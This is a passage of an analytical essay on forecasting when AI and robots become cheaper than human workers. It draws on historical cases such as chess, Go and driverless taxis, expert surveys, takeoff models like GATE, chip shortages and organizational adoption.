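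A company can copy a better model to all its users in a day, but it has to build each robot. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Robots also wear out, so buyers have to pay for the hardware again every few years. Better software can often run on the robots customers already have, but better hardware reaches them only as they replace those robots.

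Materials set a lower limit on a robot's cost. Suppose a $30,000 robot contains $9,000 of materials whose prices stay the same, while the rest of its cost falls by 20 percent a year. After ten years, the robot costs about $11,300, an average fall of only 9 percent a year. Materials then make up 80 percent of the cost.

Robot production lowers the cost of some parts more than others. The world makes about two billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. If a humanoid carries two kilowatt-hours, a million of them would use 0.1 percent of that output. Under Wright's law, robot orders would barely reduce the cost of batteries, so humanoid makers will depend on cheaper batteries developed for other products.

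By contrast, current production of precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint, is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every suitable reducer went into one. A rapid increase in robot production could therefore make reducers more expensive until suppliers built more factories. That may not take long, because making reducers doesn't require clean rooms, as making chips does, and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily. Lidar, which once cost tens of thousands of dollars, is already far cheaper.

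Safety also raises a robot's cost per task. A person can throw away a chatbot's bad answer, but a robot's bad movement can break something or injure someone, so manufacturers may need to add sensors, fit stronger brakes or run the robot more slowly.

Training data for robots is also scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but developers have to record much of the data on physical work, for example by having people operate robots by remote control. At $20 an hour, 100,000 hours of recordings would cost $2 million in wages, not counting the robots.

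### The case for a faster fall

Better software can lower the cost of robot work without making the robot cheaper. If a new model doubles the number of bins a robot moves in an hour, the hardware cost per bin falls by half. Software can also make up for simpler hardware. Denain and Rivière give the example of Physical Intelligence, a company whose robots do high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

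Binder argues that mass production would make humanoid robots cheap because their parts are similar to a car's. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces labor that costs $30 an hour and pays for itself in six weeks. That is true only if the robot replaces 168 paid hours a week, the work of about four full-time employees, and costs nothing to install or maintain. If it replaces one employee on a 40-hour week, it pays for itself in 25 weeks, which would still be excellent.

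Binder's larger argument is that once AI can do all human cognitive work, robots could build factories and more robots, so a shortage of workers would no longer limit production. Using US data on what 402 industries buy from one another, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Forethought, a research organization, interviewed Binder about this "industrial explosion", including why scarce raw materials would not be a hard barrier.

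Even with this growth, robot costs would fall slowly compared with software costs. If cumulative robot production doubled every year, a learning rate of 20 percent would lower costs by 20 percent a year, so a threefold fall would take five years. To match a tenfold yearly fall, cumulative production would have to double about ten times a year. New technology could raise the learning rate, though, and Binder deliberately leaves that possibility out of the calculation.

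Binder also expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. This could make a robot more expensive for a few years just as it was about to become cheaper than a person, although wages might rise too.

Denain and Rivière study a more limited case, in which robots suddenly become very useful but people still run the factories. Based on past surges, such as wartime production of tanks and aircraft, they expect yearly growth in output to speed up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, factories could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If they had made five million in total by then, Wright's law with a 20 percent learning rate would put the cost about 83 percent below its 2025 level. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it applies one learning rate to everything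 from the first few thousand robots to mass production.

### How errors change the date

The next table applies the waiting-time formula to some of these rates.

| Yearly fall in cost | Source of the rate | AI costs 3 times as much as a person | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Epoch AI | 5 months | 11 months | 1.8 years |
| 5-fold | Low end for Gundlach and colleagues | 8 months | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
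| 40 percent | Zhu | 2.2 years | 4.5 years | 9 years |
| 15 percent | Robot example | 6.8 years | 14 years | 28 years |

If AI costs 100 times as much as a person at the end of 2026, it reaches the threshold in autumn 2028 at Epoch AI's rate and at the end of 2035 at Zhu's. Tadepalli notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that estimates of AI's efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. The waits differ by less than that, because they depend on the logarithm of the rate. For example, a 100-fold fall takes 6.6 years if the cost falls twofold each year and 1.5 years if it falls 20-fold each year.

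For robots, small differences in how fast the cost falls matter more. A robot that costs three times as much as a person reaches the threshold in about five years if its cost falls by 20 percent a year, and in more than ten years if it falls by 10 percent.

Errors in today's cost ratio also shift the forecast. If the true ratio is twice the estimate, the cost reaches the threshold *log 2 ÷ log f* years later than forecast. The delay is less than four months for software that gets ten times cheaper each year, but more than four years for a robot that gets 15 percent cheaper each year. A rough estimate of today's cost is therefore often good enough for software, but robot forecasts need a careful one.

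The formula also assumes that the whole cost falls at the same rate. If a task needs human review that stays at a fixed cost *v*, only the computing cost *c* falls, and the total has to reach the human cost *H*:

*waiting time in years = log(c ÷ (H − v)) ÷ log f*

Suppose a person answers a complaint for $20, while an AI uses $200 of computing and $15 of review. If the review cost stays the same, computing has to fall to $5 for the AI to match the person, which takes 1.6 years at a tenfold yearly fall. The simple formula gives only about one year, because it starts from the total, about 11 times the human cost, and assumes that review gets cheaper as fast as computing. If review costs $20 or more, the AI never reaches the threshold, however cheap computing gets.

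## Choosing which date counts as the arrival of a capability

The date when AI matches the human cost is one of several that could count as a capability's arrival. Computers first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, became clearly stronger than any person in 2005 or 2006, and played at grandmaster level on a phone by 2009. A forecast of when computers would beat people at chess could have referred to any of these dates.

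### Five dates and the questions they answer

| Date | What has happened | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | A system has done the task in public, at any cost | When could a rich and determined buyer have it? |
| Reliable performance | It meets the required standard nearly every time | When can people depend on it? |
| Cost-competitive date | It does so for no more than the human cost | When does an employer save money by switching? |
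| General sale | Anyone can buy or download it | When can people outside the developer use it? |
| Common use | It does a large share of the work | When do jobs, wages and output change? |

The dates don't always come in this order. A company can sell a service at a loss for years, so general sale can come before the cost-competitive date. Common use has to be defined as a percentage, such as half of all taxi rides, before anyone can say whether it has happened.

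### Chess, Go and driving

| | Chess | Go | Driving a taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | May 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov | March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | November 2007: six cars finish the DARPA Urban Challenge |
| Reliable performance | 2005–2006 | May 2017: AlphaGo beats Ke Jie 3–0 | October 2020: Waymo opens a driverless service near Phoenix |
| Cost-competitive date | 2005–2006, on desktop computers | May 2018, on one graphics processor | Late 2025: Pony.ai reports unit break-even in Guangzhou |
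| General sale | 2005–2006 | May 2018, as a free download | October 2020, for rides in one area |
| Common use | By 2009, when phones play at grandmaster level | About 2019, among professionals | Not yet |
| First demonstration to cost-competitive date | 8 to 9 years | 2 years | 18 years |

Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, according to *Measuring hardware overhang*. It beat Kasparov 3½–2½, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out that this doesn't prove it was the stronger player. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39 percent chance of winning a six-game match.

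AI Impacts instead dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above Kasparov's 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives 2005, for a program running on an ordinary desktop processor. In late 2006, Deep Fritz, running on a computer with two standard Intel processors, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006).

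Chess computers therefore became reliable and cheap at the same time. A $2,000 computer used for 1,000 hours a year over three years costs 67 cents an hour, far less than a grandmaster would charge to analyze games. Much of the improvement came from better software. The phone program that won a tournament in Buenos Aires in 2009 examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

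The dates also depend on the type of chess. In rapid games, where players have much less time to think, a program had already knocked Kasparov out of a tournament in 1994.

AI Impacts (2020) found that computers took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at Go. The remaining steps took about two years. The version of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat a weaker professional in October 2015 ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. In May 2018, Facebook released a free program, ELF OpenGo, that had beaten four top professionals 14–0 on a single graphics chip. A slower home graphics card needed longer for each move.

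Part of the delay was unrelated to cost, because DeepMind never sold AlphaGo and other developers had to build their own versions from its published papers. The reliability date is also open to dispute, because in 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by using a weakness that another computer program had found.

Driving took much longer. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Urban Challenge on mock city streets at a closed air base. Waymo first offered the public rides with nobody at the wheel thirteen years later, and most of that time went into making the cars reliable. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) explains why games were easier. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, and a simple rule determined who had won. A car company has to run a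 fleet for years to collect comparable experience of real streets.

Between 2020 and the first reports of unit break-even, the obstacles to driverless taxis were cost and regulatory permission. California, for example, didn't let Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023. Driving is the only one of the three cases where general sale came before the cost-competitive date, because investors covered the losses.

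Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, grading 27 as overoptimistic and leaving four undecided. But they assume that some forecasters meant widespread use or cars on sale, and acknowledge that some predictions may count as true if pilot taxi services are enough. For example, a Waymo director predicted in 2014 that self-driving cars would arrive between 2017 and 2020. The first public driverless service opened just within that range, but self-driving cars were not in common use by 2020.

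### Cost clauses in a survey of experts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", with instructions to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047.

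The 2047 forecast is for when machines become cost-competitive with human workers, although the definition doesn't specify which country's workers they have to undercut. Quoting 2047 as the year when AI will be able to do everything people can do leaves out the cost condition. The date is also not a forecast of when people will lose their jobs, because the forecasters were told to disregard adoption.

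The same researchers also answered questions about 39 individual tasks, such as folding laundry, but these questions used a different definition. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. A task can meet this definition before anyone has demonstrated it, and cost hardly matters. A laundry robot would count even if folding each shirt cost $50. Grace and colleagues show both kinds of forecast in one chart but warn that the different question formats may affect the answers.

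The survey can't show how many years the cost clause adds, because nobody answered the general question without it. Other changes to the questions had large effects. The 50 percent date was 2116 when the question was about all occupations, 69 years later than when it was about all tasks, though both versions had the same cost clause. For all tasks, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50 percent point 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. With differences this large, it is doubtful that most respondents thought carefully about the words "more cheaply".

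### Pricing a brain by the hour

AI Impacts, which led the survey, had earlier tried to calculate when hardware as powerful as a brain would be as cheap as a person. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) used existing estimates of how much computing the brain does, measured in FLOPS (roughly, calculations per second). At the time, one dollar bought an hour of computing at about 10^13 FLOPS. Grace assumed this price would keep falling tenfold every four years.

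| Estimate of the brain's computing | FLOPS | Cost per hour in 2015 | Matches a person who costs $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | 2009 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, least detailed simulation | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, more detailed | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, most detailed | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

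Every row uses the same price of computing, so the dates differ by 46 years because the estimates of the brain differ. The answer also depends on which of the brain's abilities the hardware has to match. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) estimated that hardware that could move information around as fast as a brain cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, while enough storage for a brain's memories cost at most 7 cents an hour.

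The date also depends on how fast hardware prices fall. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) notes that prices had recently taken 10 to 16 years to fall tenfold. At that rate, the 2027 date in the table moves to between 2045 and 2063. AI Impacts gave a 30 percent chance that brain-level hardware at human cost had already arrived, a 45 percent chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25 percent chance that it would arrive later.

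These dates are for hardware only. If the hardware becomes cheap before anyone has written the software, a capability could already be cheap when somebody first demonstrates it, without the eight- or nine-year gap seen in chess.

### A separate probability for cost

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their 2023 forecast for a contest, run by the funder Open Philanthropy, about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less" by 2043. They set the human cost at $25 an hour. That amount has to cover the AI's inference, a share of its training cost and a robot body where the work needs one.

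"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" puts the chance at 0.4 percent by multiplying ten probabilities. The lowest is a 16 percent chance that inference falls below $25 an hour, assuming somebody has already invented the necessary algorithms.

To reach 16 percent, they started from an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS. They assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip delivered about 10^15 useful FLOPS and would cost $2.50 an hour at scale. Matching a brain would therefore have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023. But an AI might need much more or much less computing than a brain, so they spread the probability evenly over ten levels of computing, each ten times the last. They then estimated how much cheaper computing would get.

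| Computing the AI needs, in FLOPS | Chance | Fall in price needed to get below $25 | Chance of that fall | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 or less | 10% | 10-fold | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10^17 | 10% | 100-fold | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10^18 | 10% | 1,000-fold | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10^19 | 10% | 10,000-fold | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10^20 or more | 60% | More than 10,000-fold | about 0% | about 0% |

The last column adds up to 15.6 percent, excluding combinations that come to exactly $25, such as 10^17 FLOPS with a tenfold fall in price. Including those combinations would raise the total to about 25 percent, but they would leave no money for training or robots.

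The assumed chip price has held up well. In May 2023, the cheapest H100 rental the two could find cost $4.76 an hour, and by 2025 some cloud companies charged $2 to $3.

Their estimates of the computing needed look much too high for the work that AI can now do. On the physics test described earlier, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a world expert about a day, for $2.37 each. For an eight-hour day, that is 30 cents per hour of expert work. At their 2023 chip price, 30 cents buys an hour of computing at about 10^14 FLOPS. Their lowest level, to which they gave only a 10 percent chance, extends to 100 times that. Computing is cheaper now, so Astra may use several times more than 10^14 FLOPS, but it would still be well within the lowest level.

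This is a good reason to give the lowest level more weight, though it doesn't settle the question, because Astra can't do nearly all valuable work and the remaining tasks may need far more computing. If the lowest level gets half the probability and the other nine levels share the rest equally, the chance of cheap enough inference rises from 16 to 52 percent. The overall forecast rises only from 0.4 to 1.3 percent, because the forecast's other nine probabilities multiply to 2.5 percent. One of those nine, the chance of making enough chips and power, should also rise if each AI needs less computing.

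In their forecast of less than 1 percent, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not count AI that needs outsized amounts of computing, even if it is as intelligent as people, advises governments and writes well-cited papers. They think such expensive AI could exist by 2043.

### How soon an ability spreads

Open-weight models give a current measure of how quickly an ability spreads beyond its first developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between each major open-weight release and the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index from Artificial Analysis.

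When the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 2026, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had replaced it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on METR's time horizons.

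The lag shows how soon people can run a model without its developer's permission. Once they have downloaded the weights, nobody can take the ability back. The lag doesn't show when the ability becomes cheap, because Raschka compares only scores, and models with the same score can cost different amounts to run.

Mozilla reports price separately. In September 2026, the best open model was three points behind the best closed model and cost 60 percent as much. Suppose a closed model does a task for $10, and four months later an open model does it for $6. If a person charges $8 for the task, AI becomes cheap enough when the open model comes out. If the person charges $50, the closed model was already cheap enough, and at $4 both models are too expensive.

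### When the first demonstration matters most

The cost-competitive date is the right one for an employer who could hire a person instead, but some buyers would pay far more than a person's wage. Imagine an ability that costs $1 million per use when a lab first demonstrates it and gets ten times cheaper every year. A government willing to pay that much can use it immediately. A criminal group willing to spend $100,000 can use it after one year. A company that would otherwise pay a person $1,000 waits three years. If the ability is dangerous, a regulator who waits for the cost-competitive date will act three years after the first buyer could have used it.

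Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this for catastrophes that need only a single exceptional act, such as designing a deadly virus. Cost is irrelevant there because somebody has to do the work only once. Their forecast covers the risk from AI that does ordinary work in bulk, so the low probability they give does not show that a single catastrophic act is unlikely.

Cyberattacks are a less extreme case. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A skilled person might do it for less, but a criminal may not find one willing to help.

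AI laboratories may also pay more for an AI than for a person doing the same work. If only a few hundred people can do a certain kind of research and all of them have jobs, a lab may be unable to hire more at any reasonable salary. An AI that costs five times as much as a researcher could still be worth using.

Planning from the first demonstration can also be a mistake. A city that began retraining its taxi drivers after the 2007 Urban Challenge would have been at least 13 years too early. For software, the warning period can be much shorter, as with the eleven months after o3's results on the grid puzzles.

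For dangerous abilities, even the first public demonstration may be too late a date, because, as Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer can use such a model before announcing it, and so can anyone who steals it.

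## Putting cost into estimates of takeoff speed

A takeoff forecast can also use either the date when AI can do a job or the date when it becomes worth deploying. Some takeoff models include a running cost for every task, while others mainly forecast what AI will be able to do.

### Running costs in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model of the economy in which spending on computing produces better AI, AI takes over work, and the extra output pays for more computing. The model uses "effective compute", which combines chips and algorithms, so an algorithm that halves the computing needed for a result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

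At each moment, the model divides the available computing between training AI and running it. Training widens the set of tasks that AI can do, and it is a fixed cost because any number of copies can use the result. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at its starting level until the largest training run reaches a threshold size. Each tenfold increase beyond that adds the same number of tasks. If full automation needs a run 10,000 times the threshold size, each tenfold increase adds a quarter of the tasks that AI could not do at the start.

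Running the trained models supplies "digital workers":

*digital workers on a task = computing assigned to the task ÷ computing needed to match one person*

More computing at this stage can also substitute for training, as when o3 made 1,024 attempts at each grid puzzle. For tasks that call for more training than any model has had, the formula is

*running cost = minimum cost × (training run the task calls for ÷ largest run so far)^m*

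where *m* is roughly 1 to 2. The substitution has a limit, because a single technique can usually replace only a factor of 10 to 100, and a combination rarely more than a few factors of ten.

Suppose a task needs a training run of 10^31 operations, the minimum running cost is $1 an hour, and a person costs $30 an hour. In the table, *m* is 2, the running cost can rise to at most 100 times the minimum, and the price of computing stays constant.

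| Largest training run so far | AI's cost per hour of work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | – | AI can't do the task |
| 10^30 | $100 | AI can do it but costs too much |
| 2 × 10^30 | $25 | AI is cheaper than a person |
| 10^31 | $1 | AI runs at its minimum cost |

Doubling the training compute cuts the running cost to a quarter, which is enough to cross the deployment threshold. Whether the larger run is worth paying for depends on how much work there is for the AI to do. If going from 10^30 to 10^31 FLOP costs $900 million and saves $99 per hour of work, the larger run pays for itself after about nine million hours.

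In this example, the gap between when AI can do the task and when it is affordable can't last long. If training runs grow fivefold a year, the cost falls from $100 to $1 in about 17 months. The gap lasts longer if even the minimum cost is above the wage, which is more likely for hard tasks because the minimum rises exponentially with difficulty. A larger training run then can't bring the cost below the wage, and the AI stays too expensive until computing gets cheaper.

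An imaginary planner makes all the decisions in GATE and uses AI for a task only if the benefits exceed the costs. The model makes it disproportionately expensive to build up computing quickly, but leaves out the need to rewrite company procedures or get permits. It also treats manual and mental tasks alike, so a digital worker needs computing but no robot body. Both omissions make automation come too early in the model. Epoch AI presents the results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns.

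### Models that forecast abilities

GATE's gap between the start of automation and full automation comes from an earlier model by Tom Davidson. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. A summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives a best guess that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the less capable one. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that he forecasts about three years for this transition. A 10,000-fold increase over three years would require effective training compute to grow about 22-fold a year on average.

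This measure covers what AI could readily do, whether or not employers have adopted it. But the model does include the computing power needed to run the AI, which is roughly 1.7 × 10^16 calculations a second for AI that can do everything. At the chip price Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed in 2023, that would cost about $42 an hour. Many skilled workers cost more, so running costs would not delay full automation by much if computing kept getting cheaper.

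Cost could matter more in the period before AI can do everything. Davidson's forecasts are shorter partly because the model includes the work AI systems do in that period. If those systems cost several times as much as the people they could replace, few companies will use them, and they will speed up progress less than the model implies.

A more recent model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding and superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. These dates are also for when AI gains the abilities, and adoption could come later. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model for depending too heavily on time horizons. Changing one assumption about whether growth in time horizons speeds up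 can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

Time horizons don't include cost, so affordable AI could arrive later than these forecasts predict. If the LessWrong reply to Ord is right, the delay is a few months, which is small compared with 21 years.

### Effects dated too early

If the first AI systems that can do a job are expensive, their economic effects will come later than the first demonstration. *Counting AGIs* argues that if AGI took so much computing that only a few copies could run, the world just after its invention would be virtually unchanged.

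Suppose the first AGI costs $10,000 to do work that takes a person an hour. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If it spent all of that on running this AGI, it would get four million hours of work, about as much as 2,000 full-time employees do in a year. If the cost fell tenfold a year, the same money would buy the work of 200,000 employees after two years and two million after three. Reaching 100 million, which would nearly double the US workforce, would take almost two more years.

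### Progress that looks too gradual

Dating by first demonstration can also cause the opposite error. Suppose researchers first demonstrated five office tasks between 2021 and 2026, using a different expensive system each time. By the end of 2026, a single general model can do all five, at 2 to 200 times the human cost. The table shows when each task would cross the threshold if costs fell tenfold a year. The last column repeats the calculation for five physical tasks that start at the same cost ratios but are done by a robot whose cost falls 15 percent a year.

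| Task | First demonstration | Cost ratio at end of 2026 | Threshold, office task | Threshold, physical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2021 | 2 | April 2027 | 2031 |
| B | 2022 | 6 | October 2027 | 2038 |
| C | 2023 | 20 | April 2028 | 2045 |
| D | 2025 | 60 | October 2028 | 2052 |
| E | 2026 | 200 | April 2029 | 2059 |

Someone who counts demonstrations sees about one new ability a year and may expect automation to spread at the same pace. In fact, no employer saves money on any of the five office tasks until April 2027, and two years later AI is cheaper than people at all of them. The time between the first and last crossing is

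*years = log(highest cost ratio ÷ lowest cost ratio) ÷ log f*

where *f* is again the factor by which costs fall each year. A 100-fold range and a tenfold yearly fall give two years.

This bunching happens only if the costs of all the tasks fall together. If every task had the same cost ratio when first demonstrated and got cheaper at the same rate from then on, the crossings would be as far apart as the demonstrations. The rate also matters. At Zhu's rate of 40 percent a year, the five office tasks would take nine years to cross. Fixed costs of human review would spread the crossings out further.

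Bunching would make a big difference to output because the tasks in GATE are complements, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. Suppose an economy consists of five equally important tasks, AI does the automated ones in unlimited amounts, and workers never change jobs. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 (an invented value), automating one task raises the economy's total labor input by 25 percent. Automating three raises it to 2.5 times its original level, and automating four raises it to five times. Because the last few tasks have the largest effect, output depends heavily on whether they cross the threshold soon after the first ones or decades later.

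With the same 100-fold range, the robot's crossings are spread over 28 years. Physical tasks may have a narrower range, because one machine can do many of them at about the same hourly cost. If a robot is as fast as a person at one task and a tenth as fast at another, and people earn the same wage for both, the range is only tenfold and the crossings are spread over 14 years.

Better software could bring the crossing dates for physical tasks closer together. If it doubled the robot's work per hour each year, on top of the cheaper hardware, all five tasks would cross the cost threshold within about five and a half years of each other. The doubling couldn't go on for long, since a robot arm can move only so fast without breaking things or hurting people.

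Slow progress in robotics would also limit how much cheap software could expand the economy. If people still do two of the economy's five tasks because those two are physical, and displaced office workers can't move into them, labor input can't rise above 2.5 times its original level, however cheap AI gets. If those workers can move freely, the limit is 6.25 times. GATE lets users choose either assumption.

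### Why AI research may be automated first

An AI lab may have reason to pay more for AI to do research than human researchers would cost, both because researchers are scarce and because one result can affect all of the lab's computing. For a lab that spends $40 billion a year on computing, a 1 percent gain in efficiency is worth $400 million a year. Suppose a researcher who costs $1 million a year would take a year to find the improvement, and AI would find it in three months for $5 million. AI would cost five times as much, but having the improvement nine months earlier would be worth $300 million.

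This reasoning works only if the lab can't get the result just as quickly by hiring more people, for example because each step depends on the one before.

Labs also pay less to use their own models. Epoch AI guesses in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that OpenAI sells access to its GPT models at a 50 percent gross margin, so work that costs a customer $10 would cost OpenAI about $5. Labs can use new models before releasing them, too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring.

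Automating AI research first could then make other work worth automating sooner. In GATE, better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware improves only new chips. If automating AI research made costs fall 100-fold a year instead of tenfold, the five office tasks would cross the threshold within one year of each other instead of two.

Research consists of many tasks, however, and money spent on the ones AI can't do would be wasted. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none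 met its standard for an employee.

These results still leave a lot of easily checked work in an AI lab, such as making a program run faster. But cheap AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments, and chips made up most of the cost of METR's speedrun tests.

### When chips are scarce

The calculations so far assume that anyone who can pay the running cost can get the computing power. If there aren't enough chips, buyers compete for them and the price rises to what the computing power could earn in its most valuable other use, as in Restrepo's model.

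*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents future chips could run. Li and Bye used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, to calculate how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. Running the most capable models day and night, these chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, so this equals about 33 million to 167 million agents. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model.

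The estimate covers chips that manufacturers could have made by the end of 2027, but slow construction of data centers could delay their use. It also counts hours rather than finished work. Labs will also need many of the chips for training and research. If 20 percent of the computing served paying customers, the top models would supply as many hours as 28 million to 140 million employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so the supply could be far too small to replace them or more than enough, leaving aside demand from other countries.

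Li and Bye calculate that selling this 20 percent at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. That implies a price of $9 to $91 per hour that an agent runs, depending on which ends of the ranges are paired. At the upper end, an agent would have to work faster than a person to be cheaper.

A hypothetical market illustrates how a shortage of chips changes the order in which jobs are automated. Running an AI agent costs $5 an hour, and each agent replaces one worker. Employers could use 20 million agents for research worth $200 an hour, 60 million for coding worth $60 an hour, and 300 million for office work worth $25 an hour. The available chips can run 50 million agents at first, and this capacity grows 4.6-fold a year.

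| Time | Agents the chips can run | Price per hour | Work that AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 million | $60 | All of the research and half of the coding |
| After 1 year | 230 million | $25 | All of the research and coding and half of the office work |
| After 2 years | About 1.1 billion | $5 | All of it |

At the start, AI can do office work for a fifth of the human cost, but offices can't get agents because programmers' employers outbid them. This scarcity delays the automation of the first office work by about four months and of the last by about 16 months. During this time, the price of an agent doesn't follow its running cost, so a forecast based only on running cost would be too early.

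The growth rate in the example comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which measures how much work the world's chips could do running agents. Demand may be growing even faster. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI found that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. It expected large models to become more expensive and everyday users to switch to smaller ones. These figures are uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that demand for chips still exceeded supply in November.

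A shortage would also reduce the advantage labs get from running their own models. If OpenAI uses $5 of computing for its own research when a customer would have paid $10 for it, the research really costs $10. Labs would still put AI research ahead of most other uses if its results were valuable enough, but they would have to give up sales or buy more chips from others to do it. The leading labs use less than half of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, although their share may rise.

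The shortage could also end suddenly. Li and Bye point out that if revenue kept growing fivefold annually, it would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, far less than the planned chips could earn at today's prices. If demand doesn't grow faster than that, there could be too many agents for the work, and prices would fall toward the running cost.

### Whether organizations set the pace

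Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that how fast people and organizations change will do more to limit its effects. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but stayed within its control.

Medicine is one of their examples. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. If discovery takes three years and trials take seven (invented figures), instant and free discovery shortens the total from ten years to seven. Making the AI cheaper can't shorten it further. But Kapoor and colleagues want research into making testing faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulations.

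One reply is that low costs give organizations a stronger reason to change. Suppose a company spends $5 million a year on a department, and reorganizing it around AI would cost $10 million. At a cost ratio of 0.9, AI saves $500,000 a year and the reorganization takes 20 years to pay for itself. At a ratio of 0.5 it takes four years, and at 0.1 a little over two. Many managers would approve the reorganization at a ratio of 0.1, but few would at 0.9.

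However, a further fall from 0.1 to 0.01 shortens the payback only from 2.2 years to 2.0. Once AI is much cheaper than people, most of the saving is already there, so further price cuts add little incentive. From then on, the cost and difficulty of the reorganization matter more, as Kapoor and colleagues expect. Cheaper AI could still help if it did some of the reorganizing, such as connecting old databases, which would lower the $10 million cost.

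Competition could also speed up the change. A new company can build its work around AI without reorganizing old departments, and charge less than its established rivals. Those rivals then risk losing customers as well as savings if they wait to adopt AI. This pressure is weaker in hospitals, courts and government offices, where new competitors are rare or need permission to operate.

Differences between organizations would spread out the bunched dates. If the five office tasks cross the threshold between April 2027 and April 2029, and employers take one to ten years to reorganize, adoption runs from 2028 to 2039. AI labs would probably take close to one year, because their staff already work with agents and don't need a regulator's approval to change their own code. So AI research could speed up while most offices were still working much as before.
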